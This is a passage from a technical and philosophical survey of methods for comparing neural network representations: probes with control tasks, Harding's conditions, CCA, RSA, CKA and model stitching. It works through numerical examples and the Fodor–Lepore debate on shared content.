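Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies Hewitt and Liang's recipe almost unchanged, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts it to check for a different shortcut. The 2026 paper's probes take an activation vector from a language model's chain of thought (its written-out reasoning) and predict whether patching with that vector, which means copying it into another run of a model, will succeed. Vectors from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore gives all vectors at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same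 position, which keeps the effect of position and removes everything else.

All 50 probes in the main results did better than this second control. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average advantage was 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The label records how each model behaves when patched, so the same step of reasoning might count as a success for LLaMA and a failure for Qwen. The two sets of probes use the same definition of the label, but the results do not show that the directions they found correspond.

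Researchers still disagree about how much a good probe result shows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity as evidence that the activations encode a property, and holds that low selectivity leaves the question open. Williams and colleagues are more cautious, and review the research on probing for truth. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones and titled their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". Levinstein and Herrmann then found that existing probes of this kind generalized poorly. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later used new datasets and also intervened on the activations to see whether the outputs changed, which a probe alone cannot show.

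### Harding's three conditions

Harding proposes three conditions for saying that a network's activations represent a property:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

A successful probe establishes the first. To test the second, Harding asks researchers to change an activation vector so that probes for the property become less certain, while probes for other properties give about the same answers as before. If the network was using the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a language model is given "the man with the children" and assigns 99 percent probability to "is" and 1 percent to "are" as the next word. If an intervention on grammatical number changes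 the split to 50–50, the model was using number. If the model instead switches to "was" and "were", still split 99 to 1, the intervention has probably disturbed something else, such as tense.

Researchers test the third condition by looking at mistakes. In Harding's hypothetical example, the language model BERT classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a possible explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher would alter the activations until probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the original activations misrepresented the word.

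The third condition addresses the problem of error that Fodor's horse in the fog illustrates. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that the problem also arises if representing means carrying information in Fred Dretske's sense, since a state can then carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out requirements for beliefs and considers the third condition redundant for that purpose. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything, and objects that Harding ties representation to a task chosen by the researcher. Harding describes the conditions as building blocks for a theory and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

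Harding writes about single networks, but the conditions can also be applied to each of the two bird networks. Both satisfy the first condition, since probes for "owl" work on each. To test the second, the researcher would remove the information about owls from A's activations and check whether A gets worse at identifying the photographs that show owls, then do the same with B and its recordings. A may depend on the information while B does not, for instance because B identifies birds from features that the intervention did not change. In that case both networks encode the property, but only A represents it in Harding's sense.

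For the third condition, she would need errors. Suppose A calls a nightjar an owl because of its plumage, and B calls a dove an owl because it hoots. If pushing each vector away from "owl" leads A to answer "nightjar" and B to answer "dove", then both networks had misrepresented a bird as an owl.

These interventions would also reveal the mixed-up files. When the researcher pushed a recording's vector toward what the probe labels "owl", network B would become less likely to output "owl". She could notice this only because B's outputs are bird names that she understands. The link between the networks would then depend on the labels they learned to produce as well as the labels she gave the probes.

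If both networks passed all three tests, that would be good evidence that both represent owls, relative to their tasks. It would not establish a mapping between their activation spaces, because the researcher would have tested each network separately. An owl's activation vector in A might predict nothing about the same owl's vector in B except that it also lies on the owl side of the boundary. The tests are also hard to carry out. Harding points out that iterative null space projection, a popular method for removing information, repeatedly erases the directions that linear probes rely on and can erase other properties along with the intended one.

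### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) needs no labels. It starts from two activation matrices X and Y for the same n inputs, with D₁ and D₂ columns. Subtract from each column its average, so that every column is centered on zero. Now choose a weight for each unit of the first network and collect the weights in a vector w. The product Xw is a weighted sum of the units, with one number per input. A vector v does the same for the second network. CCA looks for the w and v that make the correlation between Xw and Yv as high as possible. In the form that Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, give for neural networks, the objective is to maximize

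ρ = wᵀΣ_XY v / ( √(wᵀΣ_XX w) · √(vᵀΣ_YY v) )

Here Σ_XX and Σ_YY are the covariance matrices within each network, and Σ_XY holds the covariances between units of one network and units of the other.

The denominator is awkward, and a change of variables removes it. Set w = Σ_XX^(−1/2) a and v = Σ_YY^(−1/2) b. This is called whitening, and it rescales and recombines the units of each network until they all have the same variance and no correlation with one another. The objective becomes

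ρ = aᵀMb / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), with M = Σ_XX^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_YY^(−1/2)

Only the directions of a and b matter now, so we can give both length 1. The singular value decomposition of M is UΛVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and Λ is zero except for the singular values on its diagonal, in descending order. The largest possible value of aᵀMb is the first singular value, reached when a is the first column of U and b is the first column of V. This value is the first canonical correlation. Each later singular value is the highest correlation between combinations that are uncorrelated with those in all earlier pairs. There are as many canonical correlations as units in the smaller layer, and each is between 0 and 1. If some units are redundant, so that Σ_XX or Σ_YY has no inverse, researchers remove the redundant directions first.

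Canonical correlations do not change when either network's activations go through an invertible linear map. Replacing X with XB, where B is any invertible matrix, leaves the set of linear combinations of the columns unchanged, because Xw = XB(B⁻¹w) and XBv = X(Bv). The best achievable correlation with Y is therefore the same. Adding a constant to a unit makes no difference either, since centering removes it. CCA thus ignores the order of the units, their scale and any invertible linear mixing among them.

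Reordering the rows of Y, however, changes Σ_XY while leaving Σ_XX and Σ_YY unchanged. Σ_XY is the only term in the formula that combines data from both networks, so all of the information about how they relate comes from the pairing of rows in X with rows in Y.

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced CCA to the study of deep networks, defines a neuron's representation as its list of responses to a chosen set of inputs. A neuron is then a vector with one coordinate per input, and a layer is the subspace that its neurons span. The subspaces of two networks lie in the same space because they have the same inputs as axes. The inputs therefore provide Davidson's common coordinate system in CCA.

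### From many correlations to one score

Researchers usually condense the canonical correlations into a single number. Klabunde and colleagues list two standard choices, the mean of the correlations and the mean of their squares.

Both treat every direction as equally important, although some may be little more than noise. In an example from Raghu and colleagues, layer A has 50 dimensions, and layers B and C each have 200, of which 50 match A perfectly. B's other 150 dimensions are noise, while C's are useful. CCA gives the same correlations for A and B as for A and C, even though A captures everything that matters in B and only part of what matters in C. Their method, SVCCA, therefore applies a singular value decomposition to each layer and keeps only the directions needed to account for 99 percent of its variation. It then runs CCA on those directions and takes the mean of the correlations.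 In one image network, keeping only the first 25 directions that SVCCA found in a 512-unit layer preserved nearly all of the network's accuracy.

Morcos and colleagues instead keep all the directions and weight them. Their measure, PWCCA, gives a canonical correlation more weight when its direction accounts for more of the first layer's original activations. Because the weights come from only one layer, swapping the two layers can change the score. When they added noise dimensions to artificial data, the weighted score stayed high while the unweighted mean fell.

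### Three photographs and six pairings

All of these scores can be perfect for reasons that have nothing to do with the networks. Take two networks with two units each and three photographs, with made-up numbers:

| Photograph | Network A | Network B | Network B, rows shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Wolf | (3, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 4) |
| Teapot | (0, 1) | (1, 4) | (2, 0) |

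Write x₁ and x₂ for the activations of A's units. These formulas give B's activations exactly:

- first unit of B = 3 + x₁/3 − 2x₂
- second unit of B = 2 − 4x₁/3 + 2x₂

For the dog, for example, they give 3 + 1 − 2 = 2 and 2 − 4 + 2 = 0. A perfect linear fit means that both canonical correlations are 1. In the shuffled column, the dog in A goes with the wolf in B, the wolf with the teapot, and the teapot with the dog. Other formulas fit this column just as exactly:

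- first unit of B = 1 − 2x₁/3 + x₂
- second unit of B = −2 + 2x₁/3 + 2x₂

There are six ways to pair three photographs with three photographs, and all six give canonical correlations of 1. A centered column of three numbers sums to zero, so all such columns lie in one plane. Two independent columns from network A span that plane, as do two from network B, and shuffling B's rows maps the plane onto itself, so CCA compares the same plane with itself under every pairing.

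The same happens with any number of inputs. Centered columns of n numbers lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. If each network has n − 1 linearly independent centered columns, both sets of columns span that space, and every canonical correlation is 1 under all n! pairings. This will usually happen with the 1,000 photographs and 4,096 units of the earlier example, where a regression could fit even random numbers. The result does not depend on what the photographs show, what the networks learned, or whether the rows of the two matrices correspond.

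### More inputs, and new ones

With more inputs, the pairing gradually begins to matter. Suppose each network has 512 independent dimensions and there are 1,000 inputs. Two 512-dimensional subspaces of a 999-dimensional space must overlap in at least 512 + 512 − 999 = 25 dimensions, so at least 25 canonical correlations are exactly 1, even if someone has shuffled the rows.

One can also work out the average score for a random pairing. Averaged over all n! orderings of Y's rows, no direction in the space of n − 1 dimensions has an advantage. So each of the D₁ whitened directions of the first network overlaps with the second network's subspace by D₂/(n − 1) on average, in terms of squared length. The squared canonical correlations add up to D₁D₂/(n − 1) on average, and their mean is

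max(D₁, D₂) / (n − 1)

as long as neither layer has more than n − 1 dimensions. For three inputs and two dimensions this gives 1, as it should. For layers of 512 dimensions it gives about 0.51 with 1,000 inputs, 0.05 with 10,000, and 0.005 with 100,000. A mean squared correlation of 0.5 would therefore be worthless in the first case and striking in the last. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, prove a closely related result, in which the expected total squared covariance between two independent sets of activations is also D₁D₂/(n − 1), and they correct scores by comparing them with the scores of shuffled pairs.

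The other remedy is to fit on some inputs and test on others. In the example with three photographs, add a fox whose activations in network A are (3, 1.5), halfway between the dog and the wolf. A linear map sends the midpoint of two points to the midpoint of their images, so the formulas for the correct pairing predict that network B will respond to the fox with (1, 1), whereas those for the shuffled pairing predict (0.5, 3). If a linear map relates the networks, only the correct pairing's prediction will match network B's response. For CCA, a researcher would find w and v using one set of inputs and then compute the correlation between Xw and Yv on another. Correlations that come only from having too many dimensions disappear on the new inputs.

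The choice of inputs can also matter because the networks may have seen them in training. Morcos and colleagues trained five image networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with the correct labels. They trained five more on the same photographs with one shared set of random labels, which those networks could only memorize. Both groups learned their labels almost perfectly, so on the training photographs the outputs within each group were nearly identical. On new photographs, only the networks trained on correct labels still had similar outputs.

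The memorizing networks shared their training inputs, labels and data distribution. This made their outputs agree, but only on the photographs they had memorized. Even on those photographs, their later hidden layers were no more similar to one another than to those of the networks that had learned the correct labels.

### Properties that always occur together

A linear probe takes the labels as given, and CCA takes as given which activations in the two networks correspond to the same input. Neither method requires the networks to have had the same training data or task, or the inputs to depict anything real. When CCA succeeds on new inputs, it shows that some differences among the inputs affect both networks in linearly related ways, but it doesn't identify those differences.

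A label that works for both networks can help to identify one of them, provided that the inputs are the same. Suppose a numerical label such as 1 for wolves and 0 for dogs correlates at r₁ with a linear probe's output on one network, and at r₂ with the output of a probe on the other. The two outputs must then correlate with each other at

r₁r₂ − √(1 − r₁²) · √(1 − r₂²)

or higher. With r₁ = r₂ = 0.95, this is at least 0.80. So one label that researchers can read linearly from both networks guarantees one high canonical correlation. In layers of 512 units there are 511 others, about which the label says nothing.

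Even for that one direction, the label may be the wrong description. Imagine a collection of photographs in which every wolf stands in snow and every dog on grass, and two networks that learned to tell the wolves from the dogs. Network A has a unit that is 1 for a wolf's face and 0 otherwise, and network B has a unit that is 1 for snow and 0 otherwise. The two units always agree on this collection, so the first canonical correlation is 1 and probes for "wolf" are perfect on both networks. Testing on held-out photographs from the collection doesn't reveal the difference, because the wolves in them stand in snow too. Removing the information that each unit carries makes both networks worse at sorting the animals, so Harding's condition of use also seems to hold for "wolf" in both.

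The researcher needs photographs of wolves on grass and dogs in snow, and she needs to look at them separately. If wolves and dogs are equally common, and so are snow and grass, the correlation between the two units is 1 − 2ε, where ε is the share of such photographs. With one such photograph in a hundred, the correlation is still 0.98 over the whole set, but it is −1 over those photographs alone.

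Harding mentions the same remedy for probes, running the tests on inputs where the two properties occur separately. This works for wolves and snow because wolves can be photographed without snow. Where researchers cannot separate two properties, Harding allows that it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. The network's training history may not settle the question either. Landau and Keren discuss theories, associated with the philosopher Ruth Millikan, on which a state's content depends on a history of selection or successful use. If wolves and snow occurred together in every training photograph, every success the state contributed to involved both.

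## Comparing patterns of similarity instead of individual units

Probes and canonical correlations identify directions in each network's activation space. A researcher can also ignore the directions and compare only how two networks arrange their inputs. Philosophers debated this kind of comparison in the 1990s, before it became a standard method.

Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a region in a space of activations. In his example of faces, each dimension stands for a property that affects how similar two faces look, such as the width of the nose, and faces that look alike lie close together. On this view, two people or two networks share a concept if it has the same place in both spaces.

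Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that "the same place" has meaning only within a single space, and that two spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions. Since the dimensions stand for properties, anyone comparing two spaces must first establish that a dimension in one has the same content as a dimension in the other. They wrote that this is "surely just the old semantic identity problem back again". If they were right, every comparison of this kind would presuppose shared content.

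### An experiment with color samples

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, quote this objection and propose a way around it. They show both networks the same stimuli and record the activations of a hidden layer (one between input and output). For each network, they compute the distance between the activation vectors for every pair of stimuli. They list the distances in the same order for both networks, and the correlation between the lists measures how similar the two arrangements of vectors are. The method doesn't require knowing what the dimensions stand for, and the networks may have different numbers of them.

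To test this, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the inputs in four ways, which they compared to the senses of different species. The "real" encoding gave 12 measurements of a sample's light at different wavelengths as decimals. The "binary" encoding wrote the same measurements in zeros and ones, and the "gaussian" encoding spread each measurement over five units. The "sequential" encoding contained only the three digits of the sample's number in a list ordered by color, so it still carried some information about the right answer.

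They trained five networks on each encoding, all with three hidden units. Networks with the same encoding but different random starting weights always correlated above 0.87. Correlations between networks with real, binary and gaussian inputs were above 0.8, and correlations between these networks and the sequential ones were somewhat lower.

A follow-up experiment used 61 measurements for the real encoding and varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. The others gave these results:

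| Distances compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Hidden layer and its own inputs, real encoding | 0.23 |
| Hidden layer and its own inputs, sequential encoding | 0.33 |
| Hidden layers of different widths, both real | 0.93 |
| Hidden layers of different widths, both sequential | 0.93 |
| Hidden layers, one real and one sequential | about 0.3 |

The number of hidden units evidently made little difference, and the hidden layers had not simply copied the arrangement of their inputs. The last row fits less well with Laakso and Cottrell's conclusion that networks with different senses can represent the world in similar ways. Both groups of networks learned the same five labels for the same samples, yet their arrangements had little in common. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training, which may be right, but they did not test it.

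The correlation can also be high just because the networks share labels. Suppose two networks each send every red sample to one point, every yellow sample to another, and so on for five colors, with the five points equally far apart. (This takes at least four hidden units.) Within each network, the distance between any two samples is then either zero or one fixed amount, so the correlation is exactly 1, even though neither network distinguishes two shades of red.

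### From dimensions to stimuli

Laakso and Cottrell acknowledge that their method assumes a researcher can "label each representation by the stimulus that induced it". So the method still presupposes something shared between the networks, but it is the stimuli rather than the dimensions.

An example with four inputs shows how much depends on this. Network A has a single unit and places the inputs a, b, c and d at 0, 1, 3 and 7. Network B places them at 0, 2, 6 and 14. The last column below keeps B's points in place but swaps the labels a and d.

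| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B | Distance in B, names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| a–b | 1 | 2 | 12 |
| a–c | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| a–d | 7 | 14 | 14 |
| b–c | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| b–d | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| c–d | 4 | 8 | 6 |

With the correct names, every distance in B is twice the corresponding distance in A, so the rank correlation, which compares only the order of the distances by size, is 1. The swap changes nothing in either network, but the squared differences in rank now add up to 34, and the rank correlation falls to 1 − 6 · 34/(6 · 35), or about 0.03.

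Only one of the 24 ways of naming B's points gives a perfect score. Someone who had lost the names could therefore recover them by trying all 24 and keeping the best. Methods that match networks without paired inputs are based on this idea.

Moving the presupposition to the stimuli is still progress, because a researcher can check that two networks received measurements of the same color sample, whereas nobody had a test for the problem Fodor and Lepore described. The networks may share rather little, though. A network using the sequential encoding and one using the real encoding share only the sample's line in the list and the labels.

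### Do similar distances mean similar content?

Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that Laakso and Cottrell had answered a different question. The dimensions of a hidden layer are its units, so the distances describe how similar the network's states are to one another. Creatures with different numbers of neurons may well be capable of similar brain states, but Churchland needed an argument that similar brain states have similar content, and Fodor and Lepore could not find one.

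They gave an example in which two people agree on every dimension they share. One thinks about rocks only in terms of hardness, color and weight. The other gives rocks the same values on these dimensions but also has a dimension for animacy, and considers rocks livelier than turtles. It seems wrong to say the two have the same concept of a rock. Correlating distances could reveal the difference if the stimuli included turtles. But it wouldn't if the second person considered all the stimuli equally animate, because a dimension on which the stimuli don't vary adds nothing to the distances between them.

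Fodor and Lepore also doubted that similarity of content could replace sameness of content in a theory of meaning. Cats are similar to leopards because both are felines, and leopards are similar to explosions because both are dangerous, but cats aren't much like explosions. Correlation isn't transitive either. If A's distances correlate at 0.8 with B's, and B's at 0.8 with C's, A's and C's may correlate at as little as 0.28.

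By this time Churchland had revised his view. Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, quotes a 1998 passage in which a point gets its content partly from its position relative to other points with content and partly from its causal relations to features of the environment. Fodor and Lepore asked why, if a causal connection with red things is enough to give a dimension of redness its content, a causal connection with dogs isn't enough to give the concept of a dog its content, wherever it lies in the space.

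The question applies to Laakso and Cottrell as well. When they match points by stimulus, they know before computing any distance that point 17 in both networks is a response to sample 17, so the two points have a common cause. The distances then add information about how each network arranges the samples.

Shea defends the comparison. He thinks Fodor and Lepore still assume that each unit is a dimension with its own content. He proposes that clusters of nearby points carry the content, which they get from the properties of the samples that matter for the network's outputs. Two networks with different numbers of hidden units can then have clusters with the same content. He accepts a high similarity score as evidence of this when the networks give the same outputs for the same samples. The inference from similar distances to similar content thus presupposes shared inputs and a shared task.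 Shea considers a high score sufficient for shared content but not necessary, since two networks could have clusters with the same contents in different arrangements. He mentions work by Dawson and colleagues in which networks trained on the same task ended up with quite different arrangements.

Another worry is that distances may allow several translations. Calvo Garzon (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, argues that Laakso and Cottrell's measure leaves room for this, which would support Quine's claim that nothing settles what a speaker's words refer to. It could happen in a symmetrical space. If four concepts lie at 0, 1, 3 and 4 on a line in both networks, translating each concept into its counterpart preserves all the distances, but so does swapping the first with the last and the second with the third.

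### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists came to the same method from a practical problem. They wanted to compare brain recordings with computer models, and nobody could tell them which unit of a model corresponded to which cell or which point in a brain scan. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) describes this problem of correspondence, and the method in its title avoids it. RSA works as follows:

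1. Choose n inputs and present them to both systems.
2. In each system, compute the dissimilarity between the responses to every pair of inputs, and arrange the results in a table with n rows and n columns.
3. Keep only the entries below the diagonal. The rest are repeats or compare an input with itself, so n(n − 1)/2 numbers remain.
4. Correlate the two lists of numbers.

With 1,000 photographs, this means correlating two lists of 499,500 dissimilarities each. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, points out that the procedure requires choosing two measures, one for comparing inputs within a system and one for comparing the resulting tables. Laakso and Cottrell's method is RSA with ordinary distance as the first measure and ordinary correlation as the second.

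These choices determine which differences between representations affect the RSA result. Distances stay the same when we rotate, reflect or shift a whole activation space, and multiplying them all by the same number doesn't affect their correlation. Rank correlation stays the same under any change that preserves the order of the distances. Another common dissimilarity is 1 minus the correlation between two activation vectors, computed across units. It doesn't depend on how strongly each input activates the layer either, but some rotations change it, because computing the correlation involves subtracting each vector's average over its units, and a rotation can change that average.

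Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) hold that the geometry of the points "defines the nature of the representation", a philosophical claim close to Churchland's. The method does not require this claim, because a table of distances is just as meaningful if the geometry is only one fact among others about a representation.

### Centered kernel alignment

Researchers who compare neural networks often use linear CKA, which works with inner products. To get the inner product of two activation vectors, multiply them unit by unit and add up the results. Center the columns of X and Y as for CCA, and let K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ be the tables of inner products between inputs. Then

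CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / ( √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ²) · √(Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²) )

This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when each is written as one long list of numbers. It is 1 when one table is a multiple of the other and 0 when no direction in one network correlates with any direction in the other. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) gives an equivalent formula, ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

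As *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) notes, RSA and linear CKA are close relatives. The squared distance between inputs i and j is

dᵢⱼ² = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

so the inner products determine the distances. The reverse is also true. Take the table of squared distances, subtract from each entry the averages of its row and its column, and add back the average of the whole table. The result is −2K. RSA therefore gives exactly the same score as linear CKA if we use squared distances, center the tables in this way, and compare them by their cosine. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) relies on an equivalence of this kind to extend its results about CKA to a centered form of RSA.

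The relation to CCA becomes clear if we split each network's activations into uncorrelated directions. Let λᵢ be the amount of variation along direction i of the first network and uᵢ the values of the inputs along that direction, scaled to length 1. Let μⱼ and vⱼ be the same for the second network. Then

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ·vⱼ)² / ( √(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²) )

The formula gives more weight to directions along which the inputs vary a lot. Whitening, the step in CCA that gives all directions the same variance, makes all the λs equal and all the μs equal. For two layers of the same width, the formula then reduces to the mean squared canonical correlation.

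The dog, the wolf and the teapot, with two-unit activations of (3, 1), (3, 2) and (0, 1), show how CKA and CCA differ. Swapping the two units or rotating the space by 45 degrees gives a CKA of 1 with the original. Multiplying the second unit by 10, which brings the dog closer to the teapot than to the wolf, lowers the CKA to 0.43. CCA gives a perfect score in all three cases.

CKA depends on correctly paired inputs as much as CCA does, but its score can stay fairly high when the pairing is wrong. In the example with four points on a line, linear CKA is 1 with the correct names and 0.50 after swapping the names of the two end points, because the swap nearly reverses the line and reflections don't change CKA. A score of 0.50 is also less impressive than it looks, since linear CKA averages one third over all 24 namings. The same problem arises when large networks are compared on few inputs.

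### Agreement between probes for random labels

Unlike probes, RSA and CKA don't use labels. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that CKA can still be understood in terms of probes.

Suppose a researcher gives every photograph a number, either arbitrary or meaningful (such as 1 for wolves and −1 for everything else), and collects the numbers in a vector z. She then trains one linear probe to read z from network A and another to read it from network B. Each probe maximizes the match between its outputs and z, minus a penalty for large weights. If the penalty depends only on the size of the weights, A's probe outputs a multiple of Kz and B's probe outputs a multiple of Lz. Each probe's output for a photograph is then proportional to a sum of all the photographs' numbers, each weighted by the inner product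 between the network's representations of the two photographs.

Suppose she now assigns each photograph 1 or −1 by flipping a coin, and repeats this many times. The average inner product between the two probes' outputs is proportional to ΣᵢⱼKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ, the numerator of CKA. Normalizing it by the corresponding averages for each network paired with itself gives linear CKA exactly. If the penalty applies to the size of the probe's outputs instead of its weights, the same procedure gives the mean squared canonical correlation. So CKA, unlike CCA, corresponds to a penalty that is larger when a probe reads a direction along which the activations hardly vary.

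CKA averages over all possible labelings, most of them nonsense, and gives "wolf" no special weight, so it does not presuppose that the networks share any particular label. But each photograph must get the same random label in both networks. If a researcher cares about particular labels, Harvey and colleagues suggest comparing the probes for those labels directly, or averaging over a more relevant set.

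They also studied the Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two sets of points remain after the rotation that best aligns them. A small Procrustes distance guarantees that probes on the two networks will give similar outputs on average. The converse holds only when the activations vary mainly along a few directions.

### Different geometry, same function

None of this implies that networks that do the same thing have similar geometry. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* compared recurrent networks (which process inputs step by step and feed their activations back in) on three tasks, and on each task both SVCCA and CKA separated the networks by architecture. Harvey and colleagues cite evidence that recurrent networks with different architectures can still solve a task in similar ways. They also mention that the order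 in which a network learns several tasks can affect its geometry.

Two networks can even compute exactly the same function and have a linear CKA near zero, because a ReLU unit can be rescaled without changing the output. Suppose a network has two hidden ReLU units whose activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance. One copy of the network scales up the first unit by a factor of 10, another copy scales up the second, and each divides the scaled unit's outgoing weights by 10. The copies' hidden units differ only in scale, but the first copy's table of inner products depends almost entirely on one unit and the second copy's on the other. Their linear CKA is 200/10,001, or about 0.02, while both canonical correlations are 1.

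*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that networks perfectly aligned by its weaker standard need not have a high CKA, because scaling or duplicating units changes how much each part of a network's geometry contributes to CKA. If one first removes these arbitrary differences, perfect alignment implies a CKA of 1. A low CKA is therefore poor evidence that two networks compute different things, unless the researcher has reason to think the scale of individual units is meaningful.

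Some researchers have responded by comparing less of the geometry. *The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) extends RSA to topology, which roughly means tracking which points are neighbors while giving less weight to exact distances. *The topology of representational geometry* (2025) also argues that comparing dissimilarities pair by pair misses the shape of the whole space.

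*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) drops geometry from its definition altogether. If X is the input and Z₁ and Z₂ are the two networks' representations of it, they count as similar when

I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0

This means that once we know one representation, the other adds no information about the input. The two copies of the ReLU network meet this condition, and so would a network and a badly distorted version of it, as long as the distortion is reversible. The shared input is now part of the definition, since both representations have to carry information about the same X.

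### Same geometry, different features

Like CCA, RSA can give a high score to networks that respond to different properties, if those properties are correlated in the inputs. Suppose that a, b, c and d in the example above are photographs of animals. Network A's unit responds to the animal's size, and network B's to the amount of snow in the picture. If the larger animals happen to appear in pictures with more snow, A may well place the photographs at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and B at 0, 2, 6 and 14. The names are correct and the rank correlation is 1, but the networks have no feature in common.

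Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that this kind of mistake can affect comparisons between deep networks and the primate visual system, where RSA has led to contradictory findings. Photographs differ in many ways at once, and a similar geometry doesn't show which of these differences each system responds to. Researchers who infer from a high score that a network and a brain share a mechanism may therefore be wrong, and may reach the opposite conclusion with other photographs. This supports part of Fodor and Lepore's reply, because even when the right stimuli are matched, we need a further argument to infer similar content from similar distances.

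Changing the similarity measure but not the stimuli can't separate properties that go together in those stimuli. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared people's brain activity with vision and language models, using three measures on the same stimuli. When the study replaced ordinary correlation with rank correlation in RSA, the results across brain areas correlated with the original ones at 0.99. With CKA, they correlated at 0.91. These correlations show that the findings don't depend much on the measure. The main discrepancy was that CKA gave higher scores to one region of visual cortex and lower scores to the earliest visual areas, which the study attributes to CKA's sensitivity to a few dominant dimensions.

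As with the wolves in snow, revealing the difference between the networks takes a photograph that breaks the pattern. Photograph e shows a fairly large animal with hardly any snow, and network A places it at 4.5 while network B places it at 0.5. When it is added, the six original distances still agree perfectly, but the rank correlation over all ten distances drops to 0.36. To choose such a photograph, the researcher has to suspect that snow matters, and an RSA score of 1 gives her no reason to.

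### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two networks' patterns of similarity may also match because both networks preserve similarities already present in the inputs, which can happen without any learning. If a layer has random weights drawn from a normal distribution, the inner product between its responses to two photographs is, on average, proportional to the inner product between the photographs' vectors of pixel values. Another layer with different random weights has the same average. If both layers are wide enough, their tables of inner products are almost multiples of each other, and their CKA is close to 1. CKA stays close to 1 when ReLU is added, because the average inner product then depends on the lengths of the two pixel vectors and the angle between them, which are the same for both networks.

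The agreement is genuine, but it comes entirely from the pixels, and the usual checks do not reveal this. Shuffling the photographs in one network lowers the score, as it should, and the agreement persists on new photographs.

One remedy is to measure how similar the inputs are and remove the agreement that this explains. If the two networks' distances correlate at r with each other, and at r₁ and r₂ with the distances between the inputs, the partial correlation

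(r − r₁r₂) / √( (1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²) )

measures what is left. For example, suppose that each network's distances correlate at 0.8 with pixel distances and at 0.7 with each other's. The pixels alone would lead us to expect 0.64, and the partial correlation is only 0.17. Laakso and Cottrell's networks do much better. Those with the real encoding correlated at 0.93 with one another but at only 0.23 with their inputs, so the correction hardly changes the result. Their agreement must have come mostly from training, though the five shared labels may explain a good deal of it.

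The correction can remove too much or too little. Photographs of wolves resemble photographs of dogs partly because wolves resemble dogs, so a researcher who removes all similarity between pixels also removes some of the similarity between animals. Two untrained networks may also both respond to edges or textures in ways that pixel distances don't capture, and the correction would leave that agreement in place. A network that processes photographs and another that processes captions have no common measure of distance between their inputs. The researcher would have to remove the similarity between the photographs and the similarity between the captions separately. Captions that describe similar dogs often use similar words, so this would also remove some of the similarity between the dogs.

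## Model stitching: running one network on another's representations

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a CKA near zero, so a similarity score is weak evidence of whether one network could use the other's activations. Model stitching tests this by feeding one network's activations into the other and checking whether the combination still gives correct answers.

### The procedure

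The researcher starts with two trained networks, a sender A and a receiver B. She cuts each at a chosen layer, keeps the early part of the sender and the late part of the receiver, and inserts a small new layer S, the stitch, between them. For an input x, the combined network computes

B_late( S( A_early(x) ) )

She freezes all the weights of A and B and trains only the stitch, using labeled inputs, to make the stitched network as accurate as possible. Then she compares its accuracy on test inputs with the receiver's. If the stitched network does at least as well, the two networks count as compatible at that layer.

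The stitch has to be simple, because a powerful one could learn the whole task by itself. Researchers usually allow only an affine map, which is a linear map plus an offset. In many image networks, a layer's activations form a stack of grids, called channels, and the stitch mixes the channels the same way at every position. For a layer with 64 channels of 7 by 7 numbers, this takes 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 weights, compared with nearly ten million for an unrestricted affine map between all 3,136 numbers.

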